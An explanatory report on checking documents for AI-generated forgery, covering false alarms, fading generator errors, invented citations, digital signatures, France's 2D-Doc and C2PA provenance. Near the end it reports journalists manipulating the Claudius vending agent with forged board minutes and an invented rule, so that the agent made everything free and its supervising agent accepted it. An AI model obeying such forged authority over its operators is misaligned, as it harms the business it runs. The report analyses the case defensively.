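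These percentages are uncertain because the study included only 300 genuine receipts. The 95% confidence interval for the false positive rate is 4.4% to 10.0% for Claude and 0.9% to 4.4% for Gemini. If 1% of receipts are fake, the share of Gemini's flagged receipts that are fake could be from 16% to 48%.

A small test that produces no false alarms can be especially misleading because, as Lonkar points out, zero observed errors do not mean zero risk. A check with a false positive rate of 3% would pass 100 genuine documents in a row about one time in 20. On 990 genuine receipts, the same check would wrongly flag about 30.

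Fabricated references can make up far less than 1% of the total. In İlter's corrected audit, 13 of 9,012 references were fabricated. The first automatic pass reported 49 references as missing or as carrying another work's identifier, but only five of them were fabricated. Nine in ten flags were wrong, even though the program wrongly flagged only about 0.5% of the references that were not fabricated.

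False alarms also add up within a document. If a program wrongly flags 0.5% of references and its errors are independent, a paper with 50 genuine references has a 22% chance of at least one false flag. A conference that automatically rejected any paper with an unverifiable reference would therefore reject many honest ones.

### When a second check helps

An office can reduce false alarms by investigating only documents that fail two checks. Suppose it uses both Claude and Gemini, and their errors are independent. The chance that both flag a genuine receipt is 7.0% × 2.3%, or about 0.16%. If 10 of every 1,000 receipts are false, both models would flag about eight of the 10 false receipts and about two of the 990 genuine ones, so about 83% of the receipts flagged by both would be false.

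But the errors may not be independent. A faded digit, for example, could cause both models to flag a correct receipt as not adding up. If Claude flagged every receipt that Gemini flagged, the second check would leave the share of flagged receipts that are false at 26%.

This kind of shared error ruined İlter's first audit. The program looked up each reference by identifier and title, but missing spaces in the PDF text could make both lookups fail. Of the 939 references that the program flagged as phantoms, 652 matched the works they cited. Another 208 matched no reference in the authors' files and were probably fragments of tables, captions and broken lines.

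Several contradictions in one file can also have a single cause. If a payroll clerk mistypes an employee's tax number in January, all 12 payslips and the annual tax form may disagree with the employee's tax return, creating 13 mismatches from one mistake. On a much larger scale, IBTimes UK's *1.7 Million State Pensioners Affected By HMRC Error* (2026) attributes those pensioners' overpaid tax to one calculation error.

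A reviewer can test whether several contradictions share a cause by correcting the suspected mistake and seeing which ones remain. If the right tax number resolves all 13 mismatches, they should count as one. If the salary still disagrees with the bank deposits, that mismatch needs a separate explanation.

The same caution applies when several references in one paper are flagged, because software that misreads a paper's whole reference list can flag many real references at once.

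### Which failures count most

How strongly a failed check suggests that a document is fake depends on the ratio of the failure rate among fakes to the rate among genuine documents. This ratio, recall divided by the false positive rate, is about 14 for Claude and 35 for Gemini, so a flag from Gemini is stronger evidence even though Gemini misses more fakes.

A wrong page number is weak evidence of fabrication if the title, authors and journal all match a real paper. Honest authors make this mistake, and an invented reference would rarely get everything else right. A wrong co-author is also weak evidence, because Mohta found many in a single issue. The evidence is stronger if none of the listed authors wrote the paper, because a typing error can't explain that.

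Failing to find a source is stronger evidence that it was invented when the records are complete. An obscure report may exist without appearing in any database. İlter found 19 real works that automatic searches had missed because the databases didn't list them. A published court opinion should be much easier to find, so if it isn't in the databases and the court's own clerk can't find it, as with *Varghese* in the Avianca lawsuit, it is almost certainly invented.

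### When a false alarm costs someone money

A British anti-fraud programme wrongly stopped child benefit for 23,000 families. According to Morning Star's *HMRC scheme that wrongly cut child benefits did not ‘adequately consider’ impact*, HMRC acted on data that falsely showed the families had emigrated. The National Audit Office found that HMRC had removed a check against payroll records because it was short of experienced staff. A parent still on a British payroll had probably not emigrated, so that check could have cleared many of the families before they lost any money.

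This external check covered benefit claims rather than AI-made documents, but the same thing could happen to someone whose payslip fails an automated check. Comparing the records was not necessarily a bad idea. Civil Service World's *HMRC ‘must learn lessons’ from botched crackdown on Child Benefit fraud* (2026) reports that the auditors supported the search for innovative solutions but criticised errors in carrying it out. A record of emigration justified asking a family where it lived, but HMRC stopped payments on that basis alone.

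EIN, a British immigration law website, reports in *Home Office reprimanded over data failings that risked wrongful detention* that the data protection regulator reprimanded the Home Office over inaccurate personal information. The errors risked wrongful detention at the border.

If an insurer rejected, without further investigation, every claim that Claude flagged in the first row of the table, it would refuse 69 honest customers to stop 10 false claims. If it asked each flagged customer a question first, most of the 69 would lose only a little time.

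### What to do after a flag

A reviewer should first look at the document, because the software may have misread it. Lonkar recommends showing the reviewer the relevant part of the image next to the exact characters the program read and any rule it used to interpret them. The reviewer can then see whether a minus sign disappeared in scanning. The program's report should also distinguish a search that failed to run from one that found nothing, as İlter did in the corrected audit.

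If the mismatch is real, the next step is to tell the applicant exactly what disagrees. An applicant can answer "The account number ends in 5128 on page 1 and 5182 on page 3", but not a notice that the application has failed a security check. Denny and colleagues similarly want citation tools to explain each flag and send it to the authors before peer review starts.

An explanation could also help a forger correct the document, so the office should ask for the original and not treat a corrected copy as proof. A paper original has physical evidence that a photo loses, but the original of an electronic bank statement is just another file that the applicant could have edited. For electronic statements, Ren and colleagues suggest having the issuer confirm the records or getting account information through a trusted channel. The reviewer should find the issuer's contact details independently,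 because a forger can print a friend's phone number on the letterhead.

Human reviewers also make mistakes, so Lonkar recommends recording their decisions and any later corrections. An office can use these records to count how many of its flags had innocent explanations. If it also investigates a random sample of unflagged documents, it can estimate how many fake ones the check misses.

An issuer's confirmation does not guarantee that a figure is correct. If a lender had asked the Student Loans Company about one of the 71,000 wrong balances before anyone noticed the error, the company would probably have confirmed the balance. The graduate would then have needed a chance to dispute it, for example with payslips showing the repayments.

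## How long have the telltale errors lasted as generators improved?

A check becomes useless if forgeries stop containing the error it detects, even if it rarely flags honest people. Some people expect each new generation of models to make fewer mistakes until the checks no longer work. Others expect the mistakes to last because careless forgers submit whatever the tool gives them. Both can be partly right, because generators can improve while some forgers remain careless.

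### A ceiling on recall

Let e be the share of forgeries that contain a detectable error when first generated, and let s be the share of forgers who correct the error before submitting the document. If careful and careless forgers start with equally flawed documents, then:

highest possible recall = e × (1 − s)

If a tool gets the sum wrong on 97% of receipts and no forger corrects it, adding up the prices can expose 97% of the forgeries. If a better tool gets the sum wrong on 30% of receipts and forgers correct half of those errors, the same check can expose at most 15%.

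| Forgeries with an error at first (e) | No forger corrects it | Half correct it | Nine in ten correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 97% | 48.5% | 9.7% |
| 30% | 30% | 15% | 3% |
| 5% | 5% | 2.5% | 0.5% |

Once the generator is good enough, the check misses nearly all forgeries even if no forger looks for mistakes (at least 95% in the bottom row).

Actual recall can be far below the ceiling. In the loan study by Ren and colleagues, e was 77%, and s was zero because the researchers left the contradictions in. However, reviewers raised a concern based on an edit in only 11% of the files.

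The value of e also depends on the check. It falls to 17% when counting only files that contradicted themselves, so a within-document check had far fewer errors to find than a cross-document check. The researchers' editing system had its own acceptance checks, but these examined each file separately and passed the forgeries despite the mismatches.

### Blinking in fake videos

The best-dated example of a short-lived error comes from video. In early 2018, a program called DeepFake made it easy to put one person's face on another's body. Li, Chang and Lyu (2018), in *In Ictu Oculi*, pointed out that the people in these videos hardly ever blinked. The program learned faces from photographs, few of which show closed eyes. The researchers estimated that a randomly timed snapshot catches someone blinking about 7.5% of the time, and people rarely put those pictures online.

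Their software found the face in each frame, cropped the eyes and judged whether they were open, using earlier frames to settle unclear cases. People at rest blink about 17 times a minute, so a 30-second video should contain eight or nine blinks. If blinks came at random, only about one genuine video in 5,000 would have none. The check is much weaker on short clips, because about 18% of genuine six-second clips would have no blinks. People also blink less when they read, perhaps 4.5 times a minute. At that rate, about one in ten genuine 30-second videos of someone reading a speech aloud would have no blinks.

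The software scored at best 0.99 out of 1 for telling open eyes from closed ones, but that score didn't measure how many fakes it caught. In *Detecting deepfake videos in the blink of an eye*, Lyu later reported a detection rate of over 95%. He also predicted that forgers could add blinking by training their programs on video or on pictures of closed eyes.

*Detecting Fake Videos* (Schneier, 2018) quotes a magazine report that Lyu's team received anonymous emails a few weeks after putting a draft of its paper online, with links to fake videos whose subjects blinked more normally. This doesn't prove that the forgers were responding to the draft, since they may already have been training on video. In June 2019, Lyu wrote in The Conversation's *Detecting deepfakes by looking closely reveals a way to protect against them* that the latest generation of deepfakes had adapted.

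The error therefore lasted only weeks after publication in the best fakes and about a year in fakes generally. Once a program could generate faces that blinked, everyone who used it avoided the error, including people who had never heard of the check. In the formula, e fell while s stayed the same.

### Garbled text in images

Image generators used to fill signs and documents with meaningless letters. TechCrunch's *ChatGPT’s new Images 2.0 model is surprisingly good at generating text* repeats an explanation that Asmelash Teka Hadgu, head of Lesan AI, gave the news site in 2024. The diffusion models of the time learned to reconstruct images. Writing takes up a tiny part of most images, so the models mainly learned the patterns that covered more of the image.

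TechSpot's *ChatGPT can now generate fake receipts* described garbled text as the one glaring weakness of AI images until recently. For short English documents, that changed with the release of GPT-4o's image generator, which The Daily Dot's *The era of fraud is here* (2025) dates to 25 March 2025. Users were soon posting legible fake receipts.

Newer models have improved further. *A Benchmark Dataset for MLLM-Generated Image Detection* (2026) reports clear progress in text rendering from early generators to GPT-Image-2 and Google's Nano Banana 2. Developers have good commercial reasons to improve text rendering. Google's *Nano Banana Pro available globally*, for example, advertises legible lettering in several languages for posters and product mockups. Forgers also benefit from these improvements.

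Garbled text has not disappeared everywhere. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of image generators available by 1 October 2026, notes that text accuracy still varies with script, letter size and layout. In January 2026, Vinogradov still found meaningless letters on identity documents generated from scratch. Garbled text can still expose a fake passport, but a checker who relies on it for café receipts will miss most current fakes.

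### Sums on receipts

Once the lettering was legible, people could check the figures. TechCrunch tried GPT-4o's generator within a week of its release and got a restaurant receipt with a comma in place of a decimal point and a total that didn't add up. TechRadar's *ChatGPT is now really good at faking receipts* also reported that the sums were sometimes wrong. Gould (2025) mentioned both faults in *From dummy data to deepfakes*, written for accountants in April, but thought they were usually easy to fix.

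In *You can now make realistic fake receipts with GPT-4o*, the accounting commentator Oliver wrote that the maths worked most of the time. This is hard to reconcile with the study by Zhang and colleagues, who asked for prices that added up but still got wrong sums on most of their receipts.

Part of the explanation may be that Oliver was discussing a receipt someone chose to post online, and people tend to post their best results. The number of items also matters. If a generator draws each amount correctly 90% of the time, a receipt with five prices and a subtotal will have all six amounts right 53% of the time. With ten prices and a subtotal, all 11 will be right only 31% of the time. The receipts in the study had eight to ten items.

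The same calculation shows that a modest improvement in drawing digits could turn checking sums from a very productive test into one that finds almost nothing. If the accuracy for each amount rises from 90% to 99%, the share of 11-amount receipts with an error falls from 69% to about 10%. At 99.9%, it falls to about 1%. These figures assume that the sums are right before the model draws them and that each drawing error is independent.

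Zhang and colleagues also tested a generator that OpenAI had already updated by the time their study appeared. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, recorded the release of GPT-Image-1.5 in late 2025, a few months earlier. Axios' *Hands-on with ChatGPT's powerful new image engine* (2026) describes the next version, ChatGPT Images 2.0, which came out in April 2026 with a standard mode and a "thinking" mode. The "thinking" mode could calculate the total before drawing the image, so the two modes may have different error rates. Wu and colleagues report that OpenAI had moved on to GPT Image 2.5 by October.

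No published test appears to count the wrong sums on receipts from GPT-Image-2, its successor or Google's image models. Recent studies of these generators mostly test whether software can recognise their images as AI-made. The error therefore has a known starting date, March 2025, but no known end date. The value of e for receipts is known roughly for one 2025 model and is unknown for the newest tools.

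Researchers could measure the rate of arithmetic errors with little effort by copying the printed amounts from a few hundred sample receipts for each model and having a program check the sums. They would need to repeat the test with every major release, because one version's error rate is a poor predictor of the next's.

Even a perfect new model would not bring e to zero immediately, because some forgers would keep using older tools. If 80% of fake receipts come from a new model that gets 5% of sums wrong, and 20% come from an older one that gets 97% wrong, then 23% of fake receipts contain a wrong sum, mostly because of the older model. Better models also do little to prevent errors in edited documents when the forger asks for a new total but leaves the prices unchanged, because the requested edit creates the contradiction.

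Gaetano (2026), in *Use of AI receipts in expense fraud soars*, reports that AI has become the most common way to fake receipts, overtaking templates from specialised websites. A check that worked well on template receipts may not suit AI-made ones, and vice versa.

Companies that sell fraud detection report that documents in general have become harder to judge. Inscribe's *This receipt was made by AI* lists invoices with wrong sums and receipts from shops that don't exist, and the company expected such mistakes to fade quickly. In Inscribe's later article *What happens when AI document fraud goes undetected?*, an investigator says that AI-made documents went from looking painfully fake to requiring an experienced eye and special tools. According to the article, this change took 18 months. Inscribe profits from that message and gives no error counts to support it.

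The investigator also describes newer signs, such as bank statements with rounded amounts and a transaction labelled "groceries" instead of with a shop's name, whereas real statements are messier. These signs are in the statement's content, so they could outlast drawing errors, but a forger or developer can fix them too once they are widely known.

### Invented citations

Invented citations have lasted much longer. In *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, Walters and Wilder (2023) had two versions of ChatGPT write short literature reviews on 42 topics, then looked up all 636 citations. GPT-3.5 had invented 55% of its citations and GPT-4 18%.

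In the next test in the series, Linardon and colleagues tested GPT-4o on mental health topics. Xu and colleagues asked 13 models for references in 40 research fields, and every model invented some.

| Test | Model | Citations invented |
|---|---|---|
| Walters and Wilder, 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 55% |
| Walters and Wilder, 2023 | GPT-4 | 18% |
| Linardon and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-4o | 20% |
| Xu and colleagues, 2026 | 13 models | 14% to 95% |

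The first two rows are the safest to compare because both models wrote about the same topics. Between them, the rate fell by about two-thirds in one generation. The rest of the table doesn't show a clear trend, because the tests used different subjects and instructions. GPT-4o's rate varied almost fivefold between disorders, so a change of topic can affect the rate more than a change of model.

These rates are a poor guide to chatbots that search before answering. Their rates should be much lower, since they can copy the details of a real paper instead of reconstructing them from memory. But a chatbot may answer without searching, or find a database entry for a paper that doesn't exist. To measure the benefit of search, researchers would need to ask the same model for references on the same topics with search on and off.

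Citation errors are harder to remove than missing blinks. Once a model learns how eyes close, it can apply that to every face, but each citation is a separate fact, and no general rule gives who wrote an obscure paper or which pages it is on. That would explain why GPT-4o did best on depression, the subject with the largest literature. Better training helps with well-known works, but the model has to look up the others each time.

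### Why totals can rise while rates fall

While models improved, the number of known fabrications in court filings and journals grew. These increases don't show that the models got worse. The total depends on three quantities:

fabricated citations submitted = citations supplied by AI × share invented × share of the invented ones that nobody removes

Suppose AI supplies a million citations in one year and invents 55% of them, and users remove nine in ten of the fakes, leaving 55,000. A few years later, AI supplies 20 million citations and invents only 5%, but users remove only eight in ten of the fakes, leaving 200,000. The number of remaining fakes has almost quadrupled, even though the share of citations that AI invents has fallen by a factor of 11.

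Users may well check less as models improve, so an improvement in e can make s worse. Someone who looks up three citations from a model that invents 55% of them has a 91% chance of finding a fake and learning to distrust the rest. If the model invents 5%, the chance is 14%, so most people who do the same check will find nothing wrong and may stop checking.

The share of documents with at least one fake citation also falls more slowly than the share of citations that are fake. If each citation independently has a 5% chance of being invented, 64% of briefs with 20 citations will contain at least one fake. At 1%, 18% still will. A court or journal that looks up every citation can therefore catch many careless filers even when each citation is very likely to be real. The same applies to errors in receipts with many sums, except that a program can fix all the sums at once, while each citation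 has to be looked up separately.

New cases in Charlotin's database declined during 2026, which may mean that better tools have started to prevent more errors than wider use adds. But a court may rule months after someone files a brief, so the count partly reflects older models. If false quotations attributed to real cases keep replacing invented cases, a lookup that checks only whether a case exists will find fewer problems while the number of misleading briefs stays high.

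### How many forgers correct their mistakes?

There is much less evidence on what share of forgers check a receipt before submitting it. Emails to Lyu's team show that some forgers follow detection research, or at least know which faults to avoid. Use of "delve" fell after researchers publicised it as a sign of AI writing, which suggests that honest writers adapt too. Neither example shows how large the share is.

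Correcting mistakes in generated images is getting easier and cheaper. Wu and colleagues note that current image tools let users revise one part of a picture over several rounds while keeping the rest, and that low prices make repeated attempts affordable. They caution that neither published prices and features nor public reports can establish how common misuse is. Cheaper correction should raise s, but only among people who look for mistakes.

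Forgers who try to correct a document may not succeed. Even the experts who refined their fake eye-surgery datasets got only a third of them past the tests. In the formula, s should therefore include only forgers who remove every error the check would detect.

The court cases are a poor source for estimating s because many of the lawyers, like Steven Schwartz, did not know they had anything to correct. Someone who fakes a receipt for a dinner knows the dinner never took place and has a reason to check the details. The persistence of fake citations is therefore good evidence that honest but careless users don't check, but weaker evidence that fraudsters don't.

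### Why caught forgers look careless

Forgers who correct their mistakes are less likely to be caught, so caught forgers, whose mistakes are often obvious, are an unrepresentative sample for estimating s.

Suppose there are 1,000 forgers, each with one document. Half are careful and correct any error, and half are careless and never check for errors. If 30% of the documents start with an error, 150 careless forgers submit a document that still has one, and a consistency check catches them all. The other 850 documents pass. If investigators catch 10% of those by other means, such as tip-offs or issuer confirmation, they catch another 35 careless forgers and 50 careful ones.

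Of the 235 forgers caught, 185 (79%) are careless, compared with half of all forgers. Everyone caught by the consistency check alone is careless. A fraud department that studied its own files would conclude that few forgers check their work and would expect its checks to catch far more than they do. The consistency check's recall in this example is 15%.

People who forge repeatedly are also overrepresented among caught cases. If each document has an independent 5% chance of exposure, someone who submits 88, like the Hong Kong driver with the medical certificates, has a 99% chance of being caught. Someone who fakes one taxi receipt a year rarely appears in the news or in a detection company's figures.

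Surveys can reach forgers whom nobody has caught. *Report Suggests 40% of Workers Have Used AI to Make Fake Expense* (O'Bannon, 2026) covers one such survey. The 40% figure seems high, and answers to such a question depend heavily on the wording and on who replies. The figure also can't serve as a base rate, because it is a share of workers, not of receipts. But an anonymous survey could ask people who admit to faking a receipt whether they checked the sums first, which would give a rough value for s.

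The office can also draw a random sample of all documents received, including those that passed every check, and confirm each one with its issuer. The share of confirmed forgeries that contain a detectable error is an estimate of e × (1 − s), the ceiling on the office's check, and the office doesn't need to know e or s separately to calculate it.

Carlisle's work at *Anaesthesia* came close to this after the journal began routinely asking for patient spreadsheets, although he could count only the false data he found.

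## Which checks still work when the forger runs them first?

Whether a check can still catch a prepared forger depends on what that person would need to pass it.

| Check | What a forger needs to pass it |
|---|---|
| Public rule, such as a sum or check digit | A calculation |
| Comparison of documents from the same applicant | The same details in every document |
| Lookup in an open register | A real entry to copy |
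| Comparison with the checker's own records | Access to those records, or a lucky guess |
| Digital signature | The issuer's secret key, or a genuine document with false content |
| Issuer confirmation | A false entry in the issuer's records, or an accomplice who answers for the issuer |

### Calculations and open registers

A forger can use a spreadsheet to make a receipt add up, so a public rule catches only forgers who don't check their work against it. A check that compares documents from one applicant is harder to defeat, but a forger still needs no secret information to defeat it. Ren and colleagues note that consistent replacement identifiers would have removed the clues behind every well-founded concern in their loan study. They didn't test a package with consistent identifiers, so reviewers might have found something else.

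Asking the applicant for more paperwork doesn't help much. In ICAEW's *How to spot a fake AI-generated invoice* (2026), the lawyer Arun Chauhan says that within ten minutes someone can use AI to create an email thread agreeing a price. The thread will match the invoice because the same person made both.

Looking up a company in the official register stops forgers from inventing one, because they can't add it to the register, but pushes them towards using the names of real companies. Similarly, looking up citations pushes people towards real cases that don't support the claim, and checking identity numbers makes stolen identities more valuable. Some databases used for lookups, such as Google Scholar, also contain invented entries.

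The way organisations check identity can make identity theft easier. The French deputy Annaïg Le Meur (2025) complained to the government that banks, insurers and estate agents refuse the state's digital identity app and demand copies of identity papers instead. People often email these copies, and thieves can easily steal them.

A lookup is still worth doing, because a real entry leads to a real person or company whom the checker can contact.

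### The checker's own records

In 2024, an Australian construction firm paid an AU$900,000 invoice sent from a supplier's genuine email address. According to ICAEW, criminals had broken into the supplier's system and changed the bank details. The firm's bank later recovered most of the money.

No public rule would have exposed this invoice, but the firm's own ledger would have if the firm had paid the supplier before, because the account number was new. Honest suppliers change banks too, so the next step would be to phone the supplier on a number already on file, since a reply to the email would have gone to the criminals.

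Checking a document against earlier filings also limits a forger who knows what those filings say. An applicant who remembers last year's salary can repeat it on a forged form, but then can't claim it was higher.

### Comparing a PDF with the issuer's usual files

*TrustPaper for forged PDF with Issuer Fingerprints* (El Jakani, Rhazi and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to the sick-leave certificates that French online medical services send as PDFs. Each service's software leaves a regular pattern in its files, including the fonts, the number of saved revisions and the name of the program that made them. TrustPaper learns the pattern from genuine certificates and compares each new file with it.

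TrustPaper gives some differences more weight than others. One extra redefined object in a file doesn't trigger a flag, but an unfamiliar font makes the file "suspicious". If a service never records a modification date and the file has one, TrustPaper classifies the file as a falsification. TrustPaper's report shows what the program found and what it expected, so a person can check the reasoning.

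The researchers took 60 test certificates from two invented services and forged each one in six ways. TrustPaper flagged all 300 forgeries from simulated forgers who didn't know the service's pattern, but none of the 60 from a simulated forger who did. It flagged none of the 60 genuine certificates. When the researchers removed the service-specific patterns, the same software gave every file, genuine or forged, the same score.

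The 300 successes amount to only ten different tests. The rules are fixed, so all certificates from the same service that the researchers forged in the same way got the same result. El Jakani and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial documents can't show how well the system would work in practice.

The pattern is also hard to keep secret, since every patient with a genuine certificate has a sample of it. El Jakani and colleagues suggest adding features that are harder to imitate, which would make forgery take more work but not make it impossible. They also warn that a service's software update would cause false alarms until somebody approved a new pattern. The check takes a median of about two-thirds of a second per file.

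### Planted facts

An organisation can also create a secret to check documents against. Suppose a company agrees with a supplier that every invoice number this quarter will leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 17. An invented number would pass one time in 17. A forger couldn't work out the rule from a single genuine invoice, but one who saw several might notice that the gaps between the numbers were all multiples of 17.

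A planted fact can also be one the checker made up. A lender could ask a supposed former employer about an office that never existed. A real employer would probably correct the mistake, while an accomplice might answer as if the office existed. A busy personnel clerk might do the same, so such an answer justifies further checks but doesn't prove fraud.

Once forgers learn a planted fact, it is no better than a public rule. If 50 employees know it and each has a 1% chance of leaking it in a year, the chance of at least one leak is 39%. Each use also reveals some information about the fact, so it needs replacing regularly, not just after a known leak.

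Telling applicants exactly which details disagree can reveal a check that needs to stay secret. One solution is to use a planted fact only to decide whose documents to confirm with the issuer. Applicants can then see and dispute the issuer's answer without learning about the planted fact.

### Check digits and signatures

A check digit and a digital signature both let a computer detect changes to a document. But anyone who can test a check digit can also make one, which isn't true of a signature. A forger who changes the account number 40735128 to 40736128 can make it pass the Luhn test again by changing the last digit to 6.

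With a digital signature, testing and making require different keys. The issuer creates a linked pair, keeps the private key secret and publishes the other. Signing and checking then take four steps:

1. The issuer's computer reduces the document to a number called a hash. Even a small change to the document produces a different hash.
2. It uses the private key to turn the hash into a signature, which it attaches to the document.
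3. The recipient's computer calculates the hash of the document it received.
4. It applies the public key to the signature and tests whether the result equals that hash.

A toy version of RSA, a common signature method, shows how this works. The public key is the pair 3 and 33, and the private key is 7. Suppose the hash is 4. The issuer calculates 4⁷, which is 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. The recipient calculates 16³, which is 4,096, and divides by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the hash, so the signature is valid.

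If a forger edits the document and its hash becomes 5, the old signature still gives 4 and the test fails. The new document needs the signature 14, which the issuer can calculate with the private key. A forger could find it here by trying every number below 33, but real RSA keys use numbers with more than 600 digits, so there are far too many possible signatures to try.

The recipient also has to know who owns the public key. A forger can create a new pair of keys and sign a fake payslip in an employer's name, and the signature will pass the check against the new public key. Signature systems therefore need a trusted list of issuers and their keys.

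### Signed barcodes in France

France's 2D-Doc system puts digital signatures on ordinary paperwork. *Présentation générale du CEV* (2020), from CFONB, the French banking industry's standards body, traces the system to a 2010 interior ministry project to protect the documents people use to get passports and benefits. The issuer selects the important facts, signs them and puts them, with the signature, in a square barcode on the document, according to CFONB's *Schéma de fonctionnement du CEV* (2020).

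The recipient scans the barcode with a free phone app and compares the data it displays with the page. If someone has edited the income on a tax notice, the barcode still contains the original figure. According to a government answer on the website of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, the code survives printing and photocopying.

The recipient has to make that comparison, because a forger can copy a valid barcode from a genuine document onto a false one. The app also has to verify the signature. *French 2D-Doc*, Scandit's guide to its scanning software, states that the software reads the barcode's contents without verifying the signature, so an office that used it alone would accept a barcode that anyone could have made.

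Coverage is incomplete because each issuer decides whether to join. According to an old official estimate, also published by the Assemblée nationale, French administrative procedures involved more than 20 million supporting documents a year, over 15 million of them proofs of address. By 2020, the barcode was on some of these and on some payslips, but CFONB found no law requiring private companies to use or accept it. Replying to the deputy Louise Morel in *Extension du dispositif 2D-DOC à l'avis de taxe foncière* (2025), the government promised to add the barcode to property tax notices from 2026, which would let tenants check whether a supposed landlord owns the flat.

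A forger can avoid the barcode by submitting a document from an issuer that doesn't use one. But if an issuer puts a barcode on every document, a missing one is itself a contradiction.

A document with a valid signature can also be out of date. Someone who has lost a job could show a genuine tax notice from a better year. DGFiP's *Le service de vérification des avis d'impôt sur le revenu évolue* (2023), a leaflet from the French tax authority, therefore recommends a second step. The recipient enters two numbers from the notice on the authority's website, which immediately reports whether the notice is the taxpayer's latest.

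Such a service also has to protect taxpayers. When it began, it displayed the tax authority's own figures, according to LégiFiscal's *Mise en place pour les professionnels d'un service de vérification*. In *Question écrite n° 41100*, the deputy Marianne Dubois reported that France's data protection regulator thought online access to this information was not secure enough.

### Genuine documents with false content

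CFONB warns that if an issuer enters wrong data, the barcode preserves the error. Some fraudsters exploit this limit by using forged supporting papers to get a real passport or identity card. French officials call this *obtention indue*, according to another answer from the Assemblée nationale. A passport obtained this way will pass a signature check, and the passport office will confirm having issued it. The best time to catch this fraud is before the office issues the passport, which is why 2D-Doc started with proofs of address.

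Signed PDFs have a different weakness. El Jakani and colleagues cite research in which attackers changed what a reader saw while the software still reported a valid signature. Those attacks exploited the way PDF programs decide what to verify and display, not the mathematics behind the signature, so updating the program can help.

### Getting the data without the document

In an electronic invoicing system, the supplier's accounting software sends the figures directly to the customer's software, sometimes through the tax authority. Since 2019, Italy has required most domestic invoices between businesses to go through its tax agency's exchange. If a customer no longer pays invoices sent as images, even a perfect fake image is of little use to a forger.

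Ian Pay, ICAEW's head of data analytics, thinks direct invoicing "essentially eradicates" the risk of AI-generated fakes. That is plausible for fakes from outsiders, but he offers no figures. Direct invoicing wouldn't stop a real supplier from charging for work it never did. It might not have stopped the Australian fraud either, because criminals who control a supplier's system may be able to send electronic invoices from it. The supplier and customer also need compatible software, and if the customer still accepts emailed PDFs from small or foreign suppliers, forgers can send fake ones.

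Lenders can do something similar with bank records. Typically, the applicant logs in to the bank and lets a licensed company read the transactions. The lender then receives the data without the applicant handling it, so there is no statement to edit.

The applicant still chooses which accounts to connect. A friend can lend money for a week to raise the balance, or make real payments labelled "salary". If the lender accepts PDFs from people who don't want to connect an account, forgers will submit PDFs instead.

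### Provenance records for images

C2PA is an industry standard for attaching a signed history to a photo or other file. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the history can include where the file came from, how people edited it and whether AI was involved. Cameras, editing programs and image generators can add this history.

Coverage is growing. *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* (Lynch and Hanna, 2025) announced that Google's Pixel 10 phones would add a record to every photo from the built-in camera app. *Sony Camera Verify now widely available* (Stout) reports that individual photographers can now buy licences for Sony's C2PA-based service.

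But a screenshot is enough to remove the records. The AI Incident Database describes Washington Post tests in which all eight social media platforms stripped the record from an AI-made video. In Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, a journalist posted more than 200 AI-made images and videos. LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, labelling 67%, while Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. A missing record is therefore almost no evidence of whether a photo is genuine.

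A valid record is not conclusive either. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that a photographer got a Nikon camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane. Nikon revoked the certificate behind such signatures in November 2025. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) found that months later one of Adobe's checking tools still marked the signature as valid, while another company's tool marked it as invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation.

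Golaszewski and colleagues also changed the location recorded in a Pixel photo and the displayed date of another image without the checking tools detecting either change. An official image from Arizona that passed in January 2025 failed a year later, although nobody had altered the file. They conclude that C2PA isn't ready for legal evidence or financial disclosures. Buchanan (2026) later supported this conclusion in *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* by publishing an AI-generated image that passes as an unedited Pixel photo.

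Apple's own system on the iPhone 18 Pro signs image data at the camera's sensor. Gregory, who has campaigned for such features for more than a decade, welcomed it in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (2026). But InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports developers' objection that someone can photograph a screen. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* includes a test for a real three-dimensional subject, although this is probably less useful for paperwork, which is flat.

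This objection is decisive for documents. If someone prints a forged receipt and photographs it, the camera can correctly certify that the photo is real, even though the receipt is fake.

### An AI agent that accepted forged company papers

Software increasingly reads documents and acts on them. The Wall Street Journal tested one such system in late 2025, after Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs put a version of Claude, called Claudius, in charge of a vending machine in the newsroom. Claudius ordered stock, set prices and talked to customers in a workplace chat. A second agent, Seymour Cash, supervised it as chief executive.

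In Joanna Stern's account for the Journal, republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima, reporter Katherine Long gave Claudius a PDF describing the business as a Delaware company whose mission was to bring "fun, joy and excitement" to the Journal's staff. Long also forged minutes in which the board suspended Seymour's powers and all for-profit sales. Claudius passed the news on, Seymour eventually accepted it, and everything became free.

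Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) confirms that the company had the Journal's reporters test the shop and that they found ways to get free goods. It doesn't mention the forged papers, so Stern is the source for those. Stern's account is good first-hand evidence because Stern stocked the machine and could read the agents' private chat.

Adding up figures wouldn't have exposed the papers. Searching Delaware's company register might have, if the company didn't exist, but Long could have named a real one. The best check was to confirm with the issuer. Andon Labs ran the installation, so asking its staff through a channel the journalists couldn't access would have settled whether there was a board and what it had decided.

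Claudius had dropped its prices to zero once before, when another journalist invented a company rule in the chat, with no document to examine. If the payment software had allowed only Andon Labs to approve free goods, both tricks would have failed even if the agent believed them.

The second agent was a poor safeguard because it ran on the same underlying model and, as Anthropic acknowledges, shared many of Claudius's blind spots. Anthropic found that forcing Claudius to follow procedures was one of the most helpful changes. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that a long chat history may have made Claudius lose track of its goals, and said that this version had fewer guardrails than the public one. Newer models may be harder to fool, but someone outside the conversation still needs to confirm a purported board decision.

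### Which checks to run first

An organisation can check the sums, dates and check digits on every document, since this takes almost no effort. At the same stage, it should compare the document with the organisation's own records and test any signature. It should then look up register entries, starting with those on which the decision depends.

Issuer confirmation costs more, so whether to use it depends on the stakes. As a rough guide, it is worthwhile if:

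chance that the document is false × loss if it is > cost of confirming it

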